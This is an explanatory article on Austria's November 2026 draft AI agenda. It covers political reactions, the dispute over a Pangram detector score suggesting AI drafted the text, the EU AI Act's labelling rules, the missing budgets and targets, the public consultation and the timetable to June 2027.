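The opposition Greens responded to the agenda on 20 November, the day after the speech, by again demanding the missing AI authority, Heute reported. In a press release on APA-OTS three weeks earlier, their digital spokesman Süleyman Zorba had likened the authority to the compulsory programme in figure skating and the UN centre to the free skate. When Stocker ordered the new strategy in September, Zorba said in a Greens press release that the government produced "AI slop" videos (cheap, mass-made AI content) and AI policy of the same quality.

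Business and local government associations responded more favourably. Leadersnet's *Prölls KI-Rede enthielt weitreichende Pläne für den Wirtschaftsstandort* (2026) reports that the Industriellenvereinigung (IV) and the Gemeindebund, which speaks mainly for smaller municipalities, both praised the plans. Both had good reason to, because the mission for Physical AI promises attention to the IV's members, and small data centres that heat local schools would bring investment to towns that rarely get any from the technology industry. So far neither association has had to consider what its members would pay, and mayors who like the idea of free heat may still object to the cost of the pipes.

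The ÖVP's coalition partners have been quieter. Ines Holzegger of NEOS commented two days after the speech, but APA-OTS quoted her on the planned authority, not the 15 fields. Detailed comments from NEOS and the SPÖ will matter more than the applause in the National Library, because the two parties run several of the ministries that would have to carry out the agenda.

Campaigners at epicenter.works and SOS Mitmensch went public with their demands for human decisions and a place to complain on the morning of 19 November, before the Chancellery released the agenda. Researchers in FORWIT's working group had sent their advice in October. Because both groups spoke before the text was released, their proposals are contributions to the strategy rather than judgments of the agenda.

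### The dispute over who wrote the agenda

Herbert Kickl's FPÖ attacked how the text was produced. Its press release went out at 6.30 the next morning, eleven hours after Pröll's, and did not discuss any of the 15 fields. The FPÖ (2026) relied on a quick analysis by Stefan Weber, who checks academic theses and other texts for plagiarism. Weber is well known in Austria, where the labour minister Christine Aschbacher resigned in January 2021 after he accused her of plagiarism.

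Weber had run the agenda through Pangram, a program designed to detect AI-generated text. It attributed 67 per cent of the agenda to AI. According to the FPÖ, he also found no label, no imprint and no mention of the authors.

The claim became a little stronger as politicians repeated it. Weber's own headline attributed the figure to the software. The FPÖ's headline said that AI had "apparently" generated more than two thirds of the paper. Kickl then argued that it was amateurish if the minister responsible for AI had most of his AI agenda written by AI and did not label it. (Pröll is a state secretary, not a minister.) Kickl also compared it to paying for a strategy against black money with black money. The comparison doesn't work because, unlike paying with black money, drafting a text with a chatbot is legal.

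Pröll's office hit back the same day. Heute put the words "Keine Schande" (no disgrace) above its report on the exchange.

Germany had a similar argument a few months earlier. On 13 June 2026 the weekly *Die Zeit* reported that AI had written all of at least one speech by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and probably whole passages of others. Members of parliament from the Left party then asked the government how it used generative AI, and the Bundesregierung (2026) answered on 31 July. Digital ministers are obvious targets for such stories because they promote AI tools and ask others to be open about using them.

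#### What the 67 per cent measures

Pangram is a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort texts into categories. Its developers collected many human-written texts and had language models write a counterpart to each, on the same subject and at a similar length. The program learned which patterns of wording and sentence structure distinguish the two groups. It divides a long document into passages, classifies each one, and reports how much of the text is in passages it classifies as AI-written.

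A score of 67 per cent means that passages making up about two thirds of the agenda resembled AI writing, not that there is a 67 per cent probability that the Chancellery used AI. The score also does not measure where the ideas came from. An official might have typed "write something about AI and schools" and copied the answer, or written ten pages of notes after weeks of meetings and asked a chatbot to turn them into readable prose. The two texts could get similar scores, although the official would have done almost none of the thinking in the first case and nearly all of it in the second.

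Detectors can miss AI text or wrongly flag human text as AI-written. The second kind of mistake matters here, and the evidence on it has changed a good deal. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors, not including Pangram, on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61 per cent of the essays to AI. Two years later Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared Pangram with three other detectors on almost 2,000 human texts, including news articles, reviews and CVs, and on AI-written counterparts. Pangram made hardly any errors with longer texts and was the only one of the four that could keep false alarms to one in 200 without missing many AI texts.

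Suppose the agenda has 30 passages and Pangram flagged 20 of them. If people had written all 30 and the program wrongly flagged one human passage in 100, it would have flagged 0.3 passages on average. Even with an error rate of one in ten, it would have flagged about three, so 20 flags are far too many to explain by chance.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they could have a common cause, because a whole document usually has one style. Government prose is abstract, evenly balanced and full of phrases that nobody could object to, and chatbots write in much the same way. If a ministry's style leads the program to misclassify one passage, it may do so on every page. The Chicago test used English texts and no German policy papers, so its error rates may not apply to them. Running Pangram on a dozen Chancellery papers from before 2022, when officials had no chatbots, would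 be a sensible check. If it attributed almost none of that text to AI, Weber's result would be much stronger.

Januschewsky dismisses the accusation as unreliable because it depends on an AI detector. That would have been fair in 2023 but now goes too far. The score is reasonable evidence that AI helped word a large part of the agenda, but weak evidence of how much work people put into it. AI help would be unsurprising, since the federal government offers its staff GovGPT for writing. The Chancellery could end the argument by saying who drafted the text and how they used AI.

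#### Whether the Chancellery had to label it

Article 50 of the EU AI Act already applied when the agenda appeared. Its disclosure duty for texts covers those generated or altered with AI and published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Public authorities are not exempt, and a national AI agenda is a matter of public interest.

However, the duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text or had editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication. This exception covers the ordinary case in which a newspaper editor or press officer drafts something with a chatbot, corrects it and takes responsibility for the result.

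No label would be necessary if an official read a chatbot's draft of the field on schools, removed two doubtful claims and released the rest in the Chancellery's name. The text would need a label if the official pasted 15 chatbot answers into the website without reading them. Pangram cannot tell these cases apart because the wording may be nearly identical.

The second condition seems easier to satisfy than Weber's complaint about the imprint suggests, because the website presents the text as the agenda of the Bundeskanzleramt, so readers know which institution is responsible. A missing imprint could break Austrian media law, which has its own rules on what a website must disclose about its owner, without affecting the exception in the AI Act. The first condition is probably met too, since it is hard to believe that nobody in the Chancellery read the text on which the state secretary based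 his most important speech of the year. The Chancellery therefore probably had no duty to label the agenda, even if Weber's figure is right, and no Austrian authority could currently examine the question.

Kickl has a better case politically. The Chancellery has developed a label for the administration's own AI, so readers could reasonably expect some openness about the agenda too. A sentence such as "We used AI to draft this text, and officials checked it" would have been easy to add and would have spared Pröll a day of headlines about how the agenda was written.

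### An agenda without prices

Januschewsky raised the main objection to the agenda's substance, which is that it lacks budgets, responsibilities and targets. He sells advice on AI rules and has an interest in making the subject look urgent, but readers can check his claim against the text. He also wrote that the agenda had no interim steps and that its timetable covered only when the next document would come. He cited the technology news site Trending Topics, which had also found that the government had not published a budget for the individual measures.

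The Chancellery answered that the measures are first examples and not a finished programme, which is a fair response for a draft. A government that costed every measure before consulting anyone would instead face the complaint that it had already decided.

Still, the lack of prices makes the consultation less useful, because the ratings will mainly show which ideas sound attractive. A visitor to the website can approve of free workshops, regional data centres and a mission for Physical AI all at once, since none of them appears to cost anything. For the price of the MUSICA supercomputer, the government could hold 36,000 workshops at an assumed 1,000 euros each. People who saw that comparison could tell the government which they would rather have.

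Targets would not have been difficult to draft either. The agenda could have proposed raising the share of companies that use AI from about one in five to two in five by 2030, with the economy ministry responsible and progress measured by the official survey. Commenters could then have argued that the target was too low, or that the survey counts trivial uses.

Germany took the opposite approach. At a digital summit in early November, Wildberger presented "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030", a plan with goals, indicators and measures that the federal ministries had agreed among themselves. In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), Jasmin Ehbauer and Joris Leander Kanowski called the document more of a report than a real strategy and said the ministries had been talking to themselves. They also noted that the target year falls one year after the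 current parliamentary term ends, so another government may have to answer for the results.

Austria consulted the public before seeking agreement between ministries. This gives outsiders a better chance to change the strategy but postpones the hardest negotiations. If the strategy is finished in June 2027, the coalition would have a little over two years to carry it out before the next regular parliamentary election, due in the autumn of 2029. If the strategy's targets are for 2030 or later, the German criticism will apply to Austria as well.

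### How the consultation works

Citizens can use kipppunkt.gv.at to rate the agenda's proposals, comment on them and add their own, News.at reported. Organisations and levels of government that the Chancellery invited can also take part. In his press release on APA-OTS, Pröll said that a question affecting everyone's life should not be answered behind closed doors. He asked people where the government should be bolder and which opportunities it was overlooking. He did not ask which proposals it should drop, although people can express that with a low rating.

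The Chancellery's introduction gives no closing date, no number of participants and no rule for weighing ratings against written comments. The missing rule is the most important omission, because people choose whether to take part in an online consultation, and organised groups can easily change the result. If 600 of 1,000 people approve of the screen-free primary school, and an association then persuades 500 members who have not yet rated it to reject it, approval falls from 60 to 40 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Chatbots have made this problem worse, because one person can now use them to produce hundreds of differently worded comments in an afternoon.

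Well-argued comments are therefore worth more than the averages. A teacher who explains how a blind pupil uses a computer, or a utility that knows the temperature its heating network needs, can correct a proposal even if nobody else raises the point. But somebody has to read the comments. In the winter of 2021/22, parliament received more than 100,000 comments on the bill for compulsory Covid vaccination, and the National Council passed it ten days after the review period ended. Pröll's agenda is unlikely to attract that many, but even 5,000 comments at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours to read, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

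#### Provinces and municipalities

The consultation also concerns the provinces' and municipalities' own money. The provinces are responsible for most public hospitals and for kindergartens, and municipalities maintain most primary school buildings. Mayors usually decide on building permits. If the strategy promises waste heat for schools or more time for patients, people whom Pröll cannot instruct will have to do much of the work.

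At this stage the provinces and municipalities can rate, comment and propose, with the same formal standing as any citizen. Their position will be stronger once there is draft legislation, because a 1999 agreement lets them demand negotiations over any federal bill or regulation that would impose costs on them. If the talks fail, the federal government generally has to pay. The agreement does not cover a strategy, because a strategy imposes nothing on them. The Gemeindebund can therefore praise the agenda now and still seek payment when the first draft law arrives.

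The trade union federation and the Chamber of Labour can repeat their demands on the website, but their experienced lawyers also comment on almost every bill that concerns work. For them, as for the provinces, the consultation is a first opportunity and probably not the most important one.

### From spring to 30 June 2027

The government has announced three stages.

| Period | What is to happen | Time available |
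|---|---|---|
| From 19 November 2026 | The public, the ministries and other levels of government respond | About 14 weeks to the end of February |
| From spring 2027 | The government evaluates the responses and settles technical, legal and financial questions | About 17 weeks from 1 March to 30 June |
| First half of 2027 | The strategy is finished | By 30 June at the latest |

The second and third stages overlap, so evaluation, costing and writing all have to fit into the same four months. If "spring" means 20 March, that period is almost three weeks shorter.

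The Council of Ministers usually meets on Wednesdays, and 30 June 2027 is a Wednesday. Because the Council decides unanimously, all three parties have to agree on the text beforehand. If the ministries take four weeks to check a complete draft and the coalition needs two more to settle the remaining disputes, the draft has to be ready by 19 May. There are 54 working days between 1 March and 19 May, excluding public holidays. A single team taking the 15 fields in turn would have less than four days for each, including the responses, legal questions and costs. The ministries will therefore have to work on several fields at once, and somebody will have to decide early who is responsible for each, because the agenda leaves this open.

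The ministries cannot settle some questions by June, because the plans for TikTok and the UN centre depend on other governments and the state goal needs opposition votes. For these, the strategy can at best set a next step and a date, such as a draft constitutional text by the end of the year. That would be acceptable, and more useful than another promise to examine the matter.

Experts are to help write the strategy, according to News.at. FORWIT's working group on AI is due to end in December 2026, before the evaluation begins. Unless FORWIT extends the group or the Chancellery recruits its members, the government will lose an obvious group of advisers as it starts writing the strategy.

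Funding is decided on a separate timetable. The government normally has to send parliament its draft budget at least ten weeks before the new year, so by late October. A strategy finished in June could therefore influence a budget for 2028, while one delayed until autumn would probably come too late. Parliament sometimes passes budgets for two years at once, as it did for 2025 and 2026, and new measures then have to compete for money that ministries have already planned to spend on something else.

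### Whether the strategy is late

The target set on 19 November, to finish the strategy in the first half of 2027, appears to be the first official date. On the day of the commission, Zorba complained that it had no timetable. His press release is an opposition account, not the commission itself, but it is fairly good evidence on this point because a politician who wants to show that the government never commits itself to anything would be unlikely to overlook a deadline he could later accuse it of missing.

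As of December 2026, there are no grounds for calling the strategy delayed. The AI authority is late, because Austria missed the deadline set by EU law. The two are easy to confuse, since Pröll is responsible for both and the Greens usually mention them together. One can reasonably argue that the government started work on the strategy too late, since experts had been demanding a replacement for AIM AT 2030 since 2024.

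The plan is quick by Austrian standards. It allows nine and a half months from the commission to 30 June 2027, whereas AIM AT 2030 took almost three years and missed its first target date by two years. Pröll's record with dates gives some reason for doubt, because in 2025 he promised a solution for the authority by the end of that summer. If the strategy isn't ready by 30 June, the next realistic opportunity may be the autumn, because Parliament's summer break starts in July. Upper Austria, the province with the most at stake in industry and data centres, is also due to elect a new provincial parliament soon afterwards.
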